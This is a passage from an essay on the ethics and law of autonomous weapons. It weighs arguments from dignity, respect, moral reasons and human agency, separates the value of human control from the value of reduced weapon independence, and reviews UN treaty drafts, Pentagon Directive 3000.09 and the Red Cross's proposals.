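Sparrow's fallback argument is that sending a robot to kill people expresses contempt for them. What counts as respect depends partly on shared understanding. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because of what it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that kill, which he interprets as a belief that such killing is deeply disrespectful. On this version of the argument, the wrong is the attitude people express by deploying the weapon.

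Defenders reply that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a robot, a piloted drone or a helicopter. Sparrow answers that when an officer releases a robot, the means of killing is the robot rather than the missile, and that this means can be disrespectful even if the explosion is an ordinary one. That seems right, but it doesn't show that killing by robot is in fact disrespectful.

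On Sparrow's argument, the answer depends on public opinion. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. Opinions can change, and their meaning isn't always clear. Someone may oppose these weapons because they think machines should never decide who dies, or because they expect machines to malfunction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, tries to measure principled opposition by asking people whether they agree with three statements, such as that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. None of the three mentions accuracy or civilian deaths, but a respondent who expects terrible mistakes could still agree with all of them. The study acknowledges that testing for opposition that depends on results would require questions that vary the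 weapon's performance, legality and harm to civilians. Sparrow's argument needs evidence that people would object even to a weapon they believed was safer than soldiers.

The message an act sends can also be ambiguous. Haiden imagines a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano recital. The pianist might feel slighted, but might also be glad to be reviewed by someone with many readers.

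Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow in the same journal with an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory". They also argue that sending machines is consistent with respect if an army could permissibly send soldiers but expects to kill fewer civilians by sending machines.

Sparrow had already resisted this kind of reasoning. He argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse it by saying that other soldiers kill three. We can demand that soldiers never kill civilians negligently, even if they often fail, whereas a machine offers only a lower average rate of civilian deaths. Sparrow also discounts reports that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, arguing that people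 whose lives are threatened by both options don't freely consent to the one they prefer.

He is right that a low average doesn't excuse negligence. But choosing the weapon that will probably kill the fewest civilians isn't negligent. The civilians at risk would have a serious complaint against an army that chose a deadlier method out of respect for them, even if they had consented to neither option.

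### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to what happens, or fails to happen, inside the machine. Madock (2024) sets out their two arguments in *Robot warfare*. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, and machines can only follow rules. This argument matters less for a weapon that always reaches the right verdict, by whatever means, but the second applies even to that weapon.

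One argument against autonomous weapons begins with an imagined racist soldier fighting in a just war of self-defence. He obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy soldiers, but he does so because he hates them. Most people would think it wrong to deploy him. A second soldier, a sociopath, is unmoved by killing and doesn't do it for a moral reason. Deploying him seems wrong too, and an autonomous weapon, like him, kills without a moral reason. The argument's premises are that those who make decisions about life and death must act for the right moral reasons, and that machines can't act for moral reasons at all.

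Here too the wrong lies in the weapon's independence. If a person picks the target and the missile merely flies there, the reasons that count are the person's. Human control would remove the objection only if the human had decent reasons. A remotely piloted drone operated by the racist soldier would be open to the same objection.

Part of the unease about these soldiers probably comes from distrust. A man who kills out of hatred may well shoot a prisoner when no one is watching. If his commanders could guarantee that he never would, deploying him would seem less bad, though perhaps still not right.

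The comparison between the sociopath and the machine is more doubtful. The sociopath is a person who should have moral reasons but lacks them. A bullet also lacks them, but nobody objects, because the person who fired it can have them. So the argument works only if the weapon is more like the sociopath than the bullet, and Sparrow's strong version depended on much the same assumption. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls both this argument and Sparrow's incoherent, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

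The argument also has the odd consequence that a mine that could recognise children and would not explode under them would face an objection that an ordinary mine would escape. This is because it would select its victims without moral reasons, while an ordinary mine doesn't select victims at all. The consequence doesn't refute the argument, because its defenders claim only that there is a moral reason against such weapons, which other reasons, presumably including the sparing of children, can outweigh.

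Building a machine that does act for moral reasons would not help either. As Madock notes, such a machine would be like Sparrow's robot that could suffer punishment, and there would be no point in sending it in a soldier's place.

### The freedom not to shoot

Leveringhaus rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are repugnant but defends a more modest objection, the Argument from Human Agency. People can refuse an order, and soldiers told to shoot have often held their fire, sometimes out of pity or mercy. Once an autonomous weapon has picked a human target, it will carry out its programming, and nobody can revise the decision to kill.

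This objection concerns the lack of human control at the time of the attack, but it doesn't show that the weapon wrongs the sentry. Leveringhaus accepts that soldiers in combat have no moral claim against their enemies not to attack them, so the sniper doesn't owe the sentry mercy. The weapon removes the possibility of mercy, which is a real loss because killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible.

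Since the loss violates no one's rights, benefits can outweigh it. Suppose an operation would kill 100 people if soldiers carried it out and 60 if machines did. Leveringhaus could accept using the machines, though he would require strong evidence for those numbers. A strict believer in the dignity argument would have to reject the machines and accept 40 more deaths.

People who are free to depart from orders can also do worse than they were ordered to do. Leveringhaus mentions, in another context, the American Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen Afghan civilians. A weapon that can't choose to show mercy can't choose to do this either, so the value of human discretion depends on how often people use it to spare others and how often they use it to harm them.

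### A war without people

Madock tries to refute the respect and reasons arguments with a thought experiment. Two countries agree to settle a dispute by sending only machines to fight in a zone without civilians. The machines follow the laws of war, and the losing side accepts the result, as in a duel between champions. Nobody is hurt. Madock thinks this war must be permissible, since death and suffering are what make war wrong. But the machines still can't respect their opponents or act for moral reasons, so both arguments would forbid deploying them. Madock concludes that the features these arguments point to are regrettable but aren't what makes using the weapons wrong.

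The example refutes the claim that deploying autonomous weapons is *always* wrong. It is a weaker objection to what Sparrow, and Purves and his colleagues, need to defend. Sparrow is concerned with respect for the humanity of an enemy, and a war between machines has no human targets to disrespect. Purves and his colleagues wrote about machines "making decisions about life and death", and the machines in this war make no such decisions. Both can consistently say that the imaginary war is permissible and that sending the same machines against people is wrong.

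Madock does not favour deploying autonomous weapons, and accepts that the argument could be read as support for having a human decide on every lethal use. The thought experiment is more useful for distinguishing weapons by their targets. None of the three arguments gives a reason to object when an unmanned interceptor destroys an unmanned drone over the sea.

### Mines, mortars and bombers

Accepted weapons often kill people whom nobody has considered, and this is the hardest problem for all these arguments. Leveringhaus describes an artilleryman who fires a mortar shell toward enemy positions. The shell may kill one soldier, another, or none, and no one may ever know why a particular man died. In NATO's war over Kosovo, pilots flying at 15,000 feet bombed coordinates they had received and never saw their targets. Other people had approved the targets, as in Ekelhof's example of the pilot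 bombing through cloud, but those people may have known nothing about the individuals there.

Leveringhaus compares killing with a mortar to programming a weapon to attack enemy soldiers. A person makes the main decision, to attack that army's soldiers, and the weapon only selects which of them to hit. The weapon's victim and the mortar's victim both die because they were combatants in the wrong place. In Leveringhaus's view, either all such ways of killing threaten human dignity or none do.

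The table applies each argument's demand to older weapons and to an autonomous weapon that attacks people.

| What the argument demands | Mine | Mortar shell | Bomb from 15,000 feet | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity: someone judges that this person must die | Not met | Not met | Usually not met | Not met |
| Dignity: no one reduces the person to data | Met | Met | Depends on how planners found the target | Not met if it profiles people |
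| Respect: no other agent decides who dies | Met | Met | Met | Met, unless the weapon is an agent |
| Respect: the method doesn't express contempt | Disputed | Met, by current convention | Met, by current convention | Not met, if Sparrow reads public opinion correctly |
| Right reasons: whoever selects the victim has moral reasons | Depends on who laid it | Depends on the crew | Depends on planners and pilot | Not met if the weapon counts as selecting |
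| Freedom not to shoot: someone can still relent | Lost for months or years | Lost for seconds | Lost for about half a minute | Lost for as long as it searches |

Every weapon in the table fails Heyns's demand for a judgement about each person. A critic can accept that. Sparrow notes that many people are already uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, and that the comparison with robots may increase their unease. But the argument then becomes an objection to much of modern warfare and gives no special reason to start with autonomous weapons.

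The complaint about data separates some new weapons from old ones. A weapon that identifies a fighter by his outline or his walk treats him as a set of measurements, whereas a mortar shell doesn't classify anyone. However, software that recommends people as targets also treats them as measurements, even when a human approves the strike, and a missile that searches for tanks doesn't profile people at all. The complaint therefore supports proposals to ban attacks on people better than it supports limits on independence. It is also unclear why being classified as a fighter by a machine, rightly or wrongly, is worse than being killed by a shell that doesn't classify anyone.

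The freedom not to shoot doesn't sharply separate autonomous weapons from other weapons either. After release, a missile that searches for ten minutes leaves less room for second thoughts than a mortar shell but far more than a mine, which may outlast the war. Leveringhaus thinks autonomous weapons differ because they remove human agency entirely once someone has deployed them, while even a high-altitude pilot has to decide whether to press the button. But someone also decides whether to launch the autonomous weapon. The two decisions differ in how long before the death they come and how much the person deciding knows about who will die.

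Only the strong respect argument and the right-reasons argument single out a weapon for its independence, and both depend on treating it as an agent that chooses. Sparrow's appeal to convention singles out autonomous weapons without that assumption, but only as long as the public continues to see them as contemptuous. If the weapon is a tool and public feeling doesn't settle what respect requires, then the sentry it kills suffers no wrong that he wouldn't also suffer if a mortar crew killed him.

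## Does moral weight attach to control itself or to reduced independence?

An attack can be bad in ways that don't wrong the people it kills. Perhaps the sentry has no complaint about the autonomous weapon that he wouldn't also have about a mortar crew. It may still be bad that nobody controlled the weapon, or that it did so much by itself. People often raise these two worries together, but the two can conflict. A guided missile gives its crew more control than an unguided rocket but also does more unaided, so the first worry is a reason to prefer the missile and the second a reason to prefer the rocket.

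### Three claims about what matters

There are three rival positions:

- On the *control claim*, human control over killing is valuable for its own sake. If two attacks are alike in every other way, including who dies, whether the law allows it and who can answer for it, the attack over which people had more control is better.
- On the *independence claim*, what matters is how much the weapon does without people. Of two attacks that are otherwise alike, the one in which the weapon did less by itself is better.
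- On the *purpose claim*, control and reduced independence matter only for what they secure, such as fewer mistakes or a person who can answer for the attack. If two attacks are equal in those respects, the amount of control makes no moral difference.

Something can be valuable in several ways. A bus ticket is valuable only as a means, so it has no value when the buses are free. Friendship is valuable for its own sake. Trust is valuable as a necessary part of friendship, but trust in a swindler is worth nothing.

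If human control is only a means to fewer mistakes, better software could replace it. If it is a necessary part of something valuable, such as a considered decision to kill, nothing could replace it, but control exercised without consideration would be worthless. If human control is valuable for its own sake, it adds something good to every attack a human controls, including the worst ones.

Much of the public argument is about autonomy and human agency as means to other ends. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark told the British Parliament that supporters of autonomy in weapons generally expect it to produce ethically better outcomes, while opponents usually insist that only human moral agency can restrain weapons enough. These opponents value human agency for the restraint it brings.

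The best case for valuing control for its own sake comes from outside the debate on weapons. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) points out that people admire a gymnast's control over her body or a violinist's over the instrument partly for its own sake, and that many philosophers regard self-control as a virtue. Nyholm suggests that when people act through an AI system, controlling it may be a form of self-control. If so, a military unit that keeps control of its AI would show a virtue, and one that loses control would lack self-control, as a drunk driver does.

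But Nyholm also holds that controlling another person is usually bad in itself, so the value of control depends on who controls whom or what. Weapons complicate this, because a unit that controls its weapon also has power over everyone within range. And people blame the drunk driver mainly because the car may kill someone.

### Changing one thing at a time

The claims are easier to test with pairs of cases that differ in a single respect.

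| What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Whether the officer who launches a missile understands it | The missile, its settings and the result |
| Whether a weapon flies for five seconds or an hour | How well planners can foresee its effects |
| Whether an operator must approve a list of targets | The software, the list and the operator's inability to assess it |
| Whether another machine steers the weapon | What people contribute |
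| How much control a war criminal has over a weapon | The criminal's aim and the number of deaths |

**Understanding.** Two officers launch identical missiles into the same valley on successive nights. The missiles can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers. The first officer knows this and has checked that the builders have gone home. The second unpacked the missile that morning and doesn't know about this limitation. Each missile destroys a tank. The second officer was reckless, but under the independence claim there is no difference between the attacks, because the weapons were equally independent.

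Supporters of the independence claim can fairly reply that recklessness is a fault in the officer, who might be just as reckless with a rifle. But a rule based only on independence would then permit the reckless launch. Supporters of the purpose claim can say that the second officer was lucky, and that officers who launch in ignorance will eventually kill a builder.

To remove the luck, suppose that the missile has a lock that prevents a launch whenever bulldozers are working nearby. The officer's ignorance no longer endangers anyone. The control claim implies that the launch still lacks something, and perhaps it does, because the officer can't explain why it was safe. But the engineers who designed the lock can explain it, so the concern now seems to be more about who can answer for the attack than about control.

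The length of time a weapon operates without human input does not seem to matter morally by itself. Suppose one weapon flies for five seconds to a radar on a hilltop, while another circles for an hour over an island that holds only enemy radars, waiting for one to switch on. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting something it shouldn't. The independence claim still implies that the second weapon's attack is worse, because it goes without human input for 720 times as long.

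The best reply is that the reasons for an attack can change even if its effects don't. For example, a ceasefire may begin while the weapon is still searching for a target and nobody can recall it. But a radio link for recalling the weapon would fix this without changing how it searches for and chooses targets. The reply therefore supports keeping the power to stop an attack more than it supports reducing what the weapon does on its own.

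Real weapons rarely have equally foreseeable effects over such different periods. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, are wary of Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours. In that time the planners' information can easily go out of date, for instance if the enemy moves a radar next to a school. A long flight is therefore a good warning sign, even if its length isn't what makes the attack wrong.

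An operator who has ten minutes to approve 200 targets, each shown on the screen as a number and a pair of coordinates, has three seconds per target and no way to check any of them. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this system is much less independent than one that uses the same software to attack the same targets without asking. But the approval step gives the operator no control over who dies. Veluwenkamp (2022) observes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that people in the loop may lack the information to judge whether a recommendation is correct, and so cannot know when to intervene.

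Supporters of the independence claim can answer that the software still chooses every target, so the approval step reduces the system's independence only in starting the attack. Supporters of the control claim can add that the operator can reject the whole list, for example after hearing of a ceasefire. Both are right, so the operator controls whether the system attacks but not whom it attacks.

On the purpose claim, the value of the approval step depends on what it achieves, which is a chance to cancel, a ten-minute delay and someone to blame. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports a related worry from Heather Roff, who fears that the push for physical control makes older and more harmful weapons seem preferable simply because a human pushes a button.

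A missile could pick its own target, or an unsupervised program on a ship could choose the target and control the missile's every turn. In the second case, the missile does almost nothing independently, but people contribute no more than in the first. Making a weapon less independent therefore has no value if another machine takes over the work.

Supporters of the independence claim can accept this if they count the missile and the program as one system, since they object to what weapons do without people. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) helps explain why the second machine adds nothing. It distinguishes autonomy as a condition of moral agency from autonomy as a description of what a system can do, and a program on a ship has only the latter. Battaglia takes the distinction to support the view that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong however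 advanced they are. The distinction could equally support the opposite view, that a machine without moral agency has no authority and is just a tool.

Two war criminals each set out to destroy a hospital. One flies a drone with a clear picture and complete control over where its missile lands. The other fires an old rocket that could have landed anywhere within a kilometre but happens to hit. Both attacks kill the same number of people. If control itself has positive moral weight, the drone attack is better in one respect, which is very hard to believe.

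A supporter could say that the killer's control is good but the murders far outweigh it. That is less convincing because there is no reason to be even slightly glad that the killer was in control. A better reply is that control has value only in combination with something else. Nyholm notes that Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth but considered it unconditionally good only with a good will. This reply gives up the claim that control is good for its own sake, because it treats control as a necessary part of something good.

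Now suppose that the drone's software prevents it from firing at hospitals, even when the pilot orders it to. The weapon is more independent of its pilot, the pilot has less control, and patients are spared. The independence claim implies that this is worse in one respect, as does the control claim if the pilot's control is what matters, but most people would call it an improvement without reservation.

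### Whose reasons a weapon should follow

Veluwenkamp offers another way to defend the value of control against the war criminal example. A *motivating* reason is what leads a person to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can also know the facts but be wrong about what those facts give them reason to do.

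The *tracking* condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven requires a system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, and Veluwenkamp argues that these must be normative reasons. The theory borrows its idea of control from accounts of personal responsibility. On those accounts, a drug addict who acts on a desire for the drug still lacks control, because the addict can't respond to the real reasons for stopping. By the same logic, a war criminal who orders a weapon to attack a hospital lacks *meaningful* control, however completely the weapon obeys, because the weapon responds to the criminal's motives but not to the reasons for sparing the hospital.

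That verdict is appealing, but if a weapon is under meaningful control only when it responds to what there is good reason to do, the value of meaningful control seems to come from those reasons and not from anyone's control. Veluwenkamp also shows that this reading makes it harder to say whose control the weapon is under. Classical utilitarians, for example, think that moral reasons are the same for everyone. On that view, the designer, the operator and a passer-by all have the same reason to spare a child, so a weapon that responds to that reason isn't thereby responding to any one of them in particular.

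Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to let the other condition, *tracing*, determine responsibility by itself. A weapon that always spared the right people would then satisfy tracking no matter who built it, and only tracing would require a particular kind of person behind it. Meaningful control would have two separate parts, a system that behaves well and someone who can answer for it. This view fits the purpose claim better than the control claim.

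### Are less independence and more control the same thing?

Supporters of the independence claim have a stronger reply to all of these cases. They can say that independence from *responsible human agency* is what matters, and that this agency includes the work of planners, engineers and lawmakers. An officer who understands the missile contributes more of that agency to the attack than an operator who approves an unreadable list, who contributes almost none. A program on a ship contributes none. A weapon that will not fire at hospitals expresses the agency of whoever required that restriction. On this definition, making a weapon less independent seems to be the same as gaining control over it.

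Roff and Moyes (2021) ask whether control is meant to apply to the technology itself or to the wider situation in which people use it. The merging argument depends on the wider view of both control and independence.

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a salvo of missiles that a commander fires at a particular line of enemy tanks. The missiles coordinate in flight so that no two hit the same tank, so each in a sense picks its own target. Amoroso and Tamburrini still place the salvo at the highest level of human control because the commander chose the whole line. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. They find a missing link in this case because the weapon itself appears to decide what to target, though they call the case borderline.

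After launch, the two kinds of missile do fairly similar things without people, but they differ in how much a person decided beforehand. This difference mattered in Afghanistan, where the Royal Air Force's earlier Brimstone was incompatible with the rules of engagement because it had only an autonomous mode. The RAF therefore asked for a laser-guided version that let a person choose the target.

The two claims still differ if independence means, as it ordinarily does, what a weapon does by itself. Suppose a crew fires 100 unguided rockets at tanks, and 40 miss by chance. If the crew fires 100 guided missiles instead, 8 miss because the software homes in on the wrong object, and 2 miss by chance.

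| Result of 100 shots | Unguided rocket | Guided missile |
|---|---|---|
| Hits what the crew aimed at | 60 | 90 |
| Software picks something else | 0 | 8 |
| Chance sends it elsewhere | 40 | 2 |

The missile does more by itself than the rocket, and it also carries out the crew's choice more often. If independence means everything the crew didn't determine, the rocket scores 40 and the missile 10, which makes the unguided rocket the more independent weapon. That definition makes the two claims equivalent, but only by counting a gust of wind as independence. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand report Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people use autonomous technologies to gain more control. That argument would make no sense if autonomy and control were opposites.

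Nor does depending on people amount to being under their control. The operator who flips a coin determines everything and controls nothing worth controlling. Control can also be scattered. Nyholm lists five aspects of it:

- whether a thing follows a person's values or instructions
- whether the person understands it
- whether the person can monitor it
- whether the person can intervene
- whether the person can change or stop it

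If five people in different offices have one aspect each, the weapon depends on people at every stage, but none of them controls it.

So the claims merge only if "human agency" means informed contributions by people who can influence the result and answer for it. This is a sensible thing to care about. But someone who adopts that definition no longer wants weapons to do less, and has no objection to a missile that searches for ten minutes in an area where its crew has just seen only enemy tanks. They have given up the original independence claim, which implies that such a missile is objectionable.

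### Safeguard, bearer of accountability, moral agent

The purpose claim handles all five pairs, but partly because its list of purposes is open, so its supporters can add whatever seems to be missing from an attack. The claim is worth testing only if the list is fixed in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini offer a fixed list of three roles for the person, all of which a system of control must always fulfil.

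The person must first be a "fail-safe actor" who catches mistakes that engineered safeguards miss. Software and people tend to make different mistakes. In tests with deliberately misleading inputs, recognition software has misclassified school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A weapon could therefore perform better than soldiers on average and still make a disastrous mistake that any soldier would have avoided.

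A person who serves as an "accountability attractor" must have enough control for a court to convict them if they commit a crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that a commander could truthfully blame the result on a bizarre error of perception or a sudden change on the battlefield. Commanders can predict an attack's results only if the battlefield resembles the one they have in mind, and they have less reason to be confident that it does when the place is crowded and confusing.

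Finally, as a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that decisions about people's lives, bodies and property come from a moral agent. This role rests on the dignity argument. The philosopher Susanne Burri rejects that argument. She compares a robot attacking a combatant to a lion hunting its prey, and says the lion shows no disrespect. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that Burri treats the decision to take a life as merely a check on whether the target is legitimate. They explain what they value, but they don't show that a weapon without moral agency decides anything.

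The roles come apart in the cases above:

| Case | Safeguard | Accountability | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who doesn't understand the missile | No | For recklessness | Yes, but uninformed |
| Operator with an unreadable list | Only by rejecting all of it | Mostly in name | Barely |
| Missile steered by an unsupervised program | No | Only for releasing it | Only at release |
| War criminal in full control of a drone | No | Yes | Yes, a wicked one |

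The war criminal fills two of the three roles, which shows that a person's presence can't be enough and is a good reason to require all three roles together. The roles are valuable in different ways. A person acting as a safeguard is a means, and better software could in principle replace them. Some control is a necessary part of accountability, because it is unfair to hold people to account for what they had no influence over. The moral agent's role, if it has value at all, is also necessary, since a machine could fill it only by becoming a moral agent itself.

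Requiring all three roles in every case is harder to justify. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that systems defending against incoming shells may attack under human supervision alone. These systems don't target people, so the moral agent has little to decide. The roles could also conflict. If software became a better safeguard than any available person, keeping the person in charge would lead to more deaths, and only the other two roles could justify it. Amoroso and Tamburrini base their case more on duties than on consequences, so they would presumably keep the person. Anyone unconvinced by the dignity argument would have to ask whether planners could be held accountable instead.

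Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control AI in various ways, and that workable policies for weapons need a careful taxonomy of these forms of control. The purpose of control is a good place to start, because it affects who should have control and when. If the purpose is accuracy, people should be involved wherever tests show that they reduce mistakes, which may be only in deciding where to use the weapon. If the purpose is responsibility, there is more freedom about where to involve people, as long as responsibility is clearly assigned beforehand to people who know enough. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a person close to the killing.

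People may also want human control because it builds public trust. A human backup in a self-driving car might reassure pedestrians even if it made the car no safer. Relying on human control for this purpose is dangerous with a weapon, because the operator with the unreadable list would give the public false reassurance.

### Control gaps

On another view, the purpose of control is to keep risk acceptable. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either a harm is blameless or someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable.

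Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

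This works against their definition, but less well against Robert Sparrow's argument. Sparrow holds that armies shouldn't fight with weapons whose killings no one can justly answer for. He doesn't need to say that blame is fitting in such a case, only that an army shouldn't create it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing when they say that critics use the wrong comparison. Sparrow observes that a human who did what his imaginary aircraft does would face a war crimes charge. They reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, whom nobody blames either.

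Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose *control gaps* in place of responsibility gaps. A system has a control gap if it has less control over its actions than morality requires, whether it really responds to moral reasons or only behaves as if it did. A drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol has impaired the driver's ability to respond to reasons, which exposes others to unacceptable risk. A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not have one, however terrible the crash. The gap exists before anything goes wrong, and the people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close it.

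They describe four ways to do so. Applied to the weapon that confuses bulldozers with tanks, these would be:

- turning it into a moral agent, which no one can do at present
- giving operators meaningful control, with the information and the means to stop a mistaken attack
- engineering it to be safer, for instance with a smaller warhead or a mechanism that shuts it down after an hour
- restricting its use by regulation, for instance to places far from farms and building sites

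Human control is only one of the four. Safer engineering and regulation instead lower the risk, and therefore the amount of control the weapon needs. A defender of the control claim would have to say that something is missing when engineers and regulators close the gap without an operator. However, regulators are people too, and their restrictions are a kind of prior control.

The account has the advantage of treating a weapon's independence as neither good nor bad until the risk is known. It also doesn't imply that a machine is acceptable just because it is safer than a soldier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the standard for machines may be stricter, because we forgive people for flaws that are part of being human. But they don't say how much risk is acceptable in war, where soldiers kill deliberately and lawfully. And if being killed without human judgement is wrong in itself, lowering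 the risk of accidents doesn't remove that wrong.

### Enough control or as much as possible

Nyholm doubts that more control is always better, as it presumably would be if control were valuable for its own sake. Even in ordinary life, he notes, people criticise "control freaks". He also repeats Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it stops at once and causes a pile-up. *Too Much Control* (2022) argues that too much control can be a problem for de-escalation in war.

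A control gap, by contrast, exists only when control falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold allows a weapon at most 1 wrongful attack per 1,000 launches. The weapon makes 3 per 1,000 without a human check, 0.9 with one reviewer and 0.8 with two. The first reviewer closes the gap, so the threshold doesn't require the second. But over 10,000 launches, the second would still prevent one wrongful attack on average. An army can be required only to meet a threshold even though each further reduction in risk is worth something.

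For the other purposes, the value of control changes differently as control increases. An officer who knows the weapon's error rate and was free to refuse can answer for a launch, so a second officer's signature adds little and may blur who decided. A moral agent's judgement about a single tank is either present or absent, but it comes in degrees when a commander approves a category of targets in an area. So there is no reason to expect a single relationship between the amount of control and its value. This may be why, as Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway?* reports, there is still no consensus on the threshold.

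*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) would prohibit weapons that no one can override after release, while allowing some that a person supervises. This seems to draw the line in the wrong place. It would prohibit a missile that no one can override as it searches for ten minutes among tanks the launch crew has just seen, but could allow a supervised weapon whose operator has two seconds to react. Wood, who thinks control before release can be enough, would accept that missile, and so would most people who judge it by the risk it poses.

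The kind of task matters at least as much as the amount of control. Suppose one drone flies itself but attacks only what its operator picks, while another is steered by hand but picks its own targets. Almost nobody thinks the self-flying drone is worse, though it might be if independence were bad in itself, since it flies unaided for hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini's view explains why. Their main concern is machines replacing people in "morally sensitive tasks", which include selecting and attacking targets but usually not holding an altitude.

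Navigation has more moral weight when it affects who gets hurt. Software may route a drone carrying a bomb over a crowded town or an empty field, which matters if the drone crashes. The choice of where to search also largely determines who is attacked. If software sends a drone to one of two villages and the operator approves a target there, the operator has chosen only among the people in that village, because the software had already excluded everyone in the other.

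## Should the law limit a weapon's independence or require human control?

A treaty could limit a weapon's independence by forbidding armies to use weapons that select and attack people by themselves. This rule would not affect unguided rockets or piloted drones. A treaty could instead require an officer to judge each attack, whatever weapon the unit uses. This duty would apply to a rocket crew as much as to someone launching a missile that finds its own target. Most real proposals combine both kinds of rule, which have different weaknesses.

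### Too many weapons, or too little thought

A flat ban on weapons that select and attack targets unaided would prohibit the guns and interceptors that protect ships. Suppose a ship's radar first detects eight missiles when they are 27 kilometres away and flying at 900 metres a second. They would arrive in 30 seconds, so an operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot could approve shots at only three of them. In the expert group's final week of talks, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate argued that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds.

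Lawmakers can exempt such systems, but the effect then depends largely on how the law describes them, which states negotiate. In November 2024 the expert group provisionally agreed to cover systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The September 2026 text covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target. Suppose an operator marks twenty vehicles as military and a drone then decides alone which of them to hit. The older wording covers the drone because it selects targets, but under the newer wording its manufacturer could argue that it isn't covered because a person identified them.

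The newer text may also cover too much. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, examines the text's phrase "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Under the new phrase, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could send data to one. States might then have to give the sensor a legal review meant for weapons.

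A duty of human judgement avoids these disputes because it applies to any weapon, but people can comply with it formally without exercising judgement. An operator who approves 200 targets they cannot interpret in ten minutes has formally made 200 decisions. A law could require at least a minute for each target, but the operator could let that minute pass without examining the target. Bangladesh's delegate wanted the expert group's text to rule out human involvement that was merely remote or procedural.

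A 2024 draft tried to close this loophole by extending its description to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported the clause as a guard against bad-faith readings. The main sentence of the 2026 description has no equivalent clause. Restoring it would help, but someone would still have to decide how much input counts as nominal.

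### What the Pentagon requires

The American directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, mostly places a flexible duty on people. Designers must build the weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate. American officials have argued in Geneva that no single level suits every weapon, and that judgment doesn't require manual control, because commanders also exercise it when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon. The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, including weapons that attack people.

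Its procedures are more demanding. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Developers have to test the weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further instructions.

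Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. This exemption solves the problem of the eight missiles while still treating the defences as autonomous. But the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The department can rewrite all of these rules by itself, and the update that the president ordered in June 2026 may do so.

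Although "appropriate" is vague, the review is useful because it requires named officials to look at test results before anyone uses the weapon. But it can't reassure another country, because two governments could both promise appropriate judgement when one meant a person approving each strike and the other meant a general choosing a province.

### The Red Cross's bans and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. Its aim, according to an advocacy paper, is to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones, not to ban them all (ICRC, 2026). In August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly appealed for a treaty that would prohibit both unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects their users can't adequately foresee, and weapons aimed at people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt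 renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

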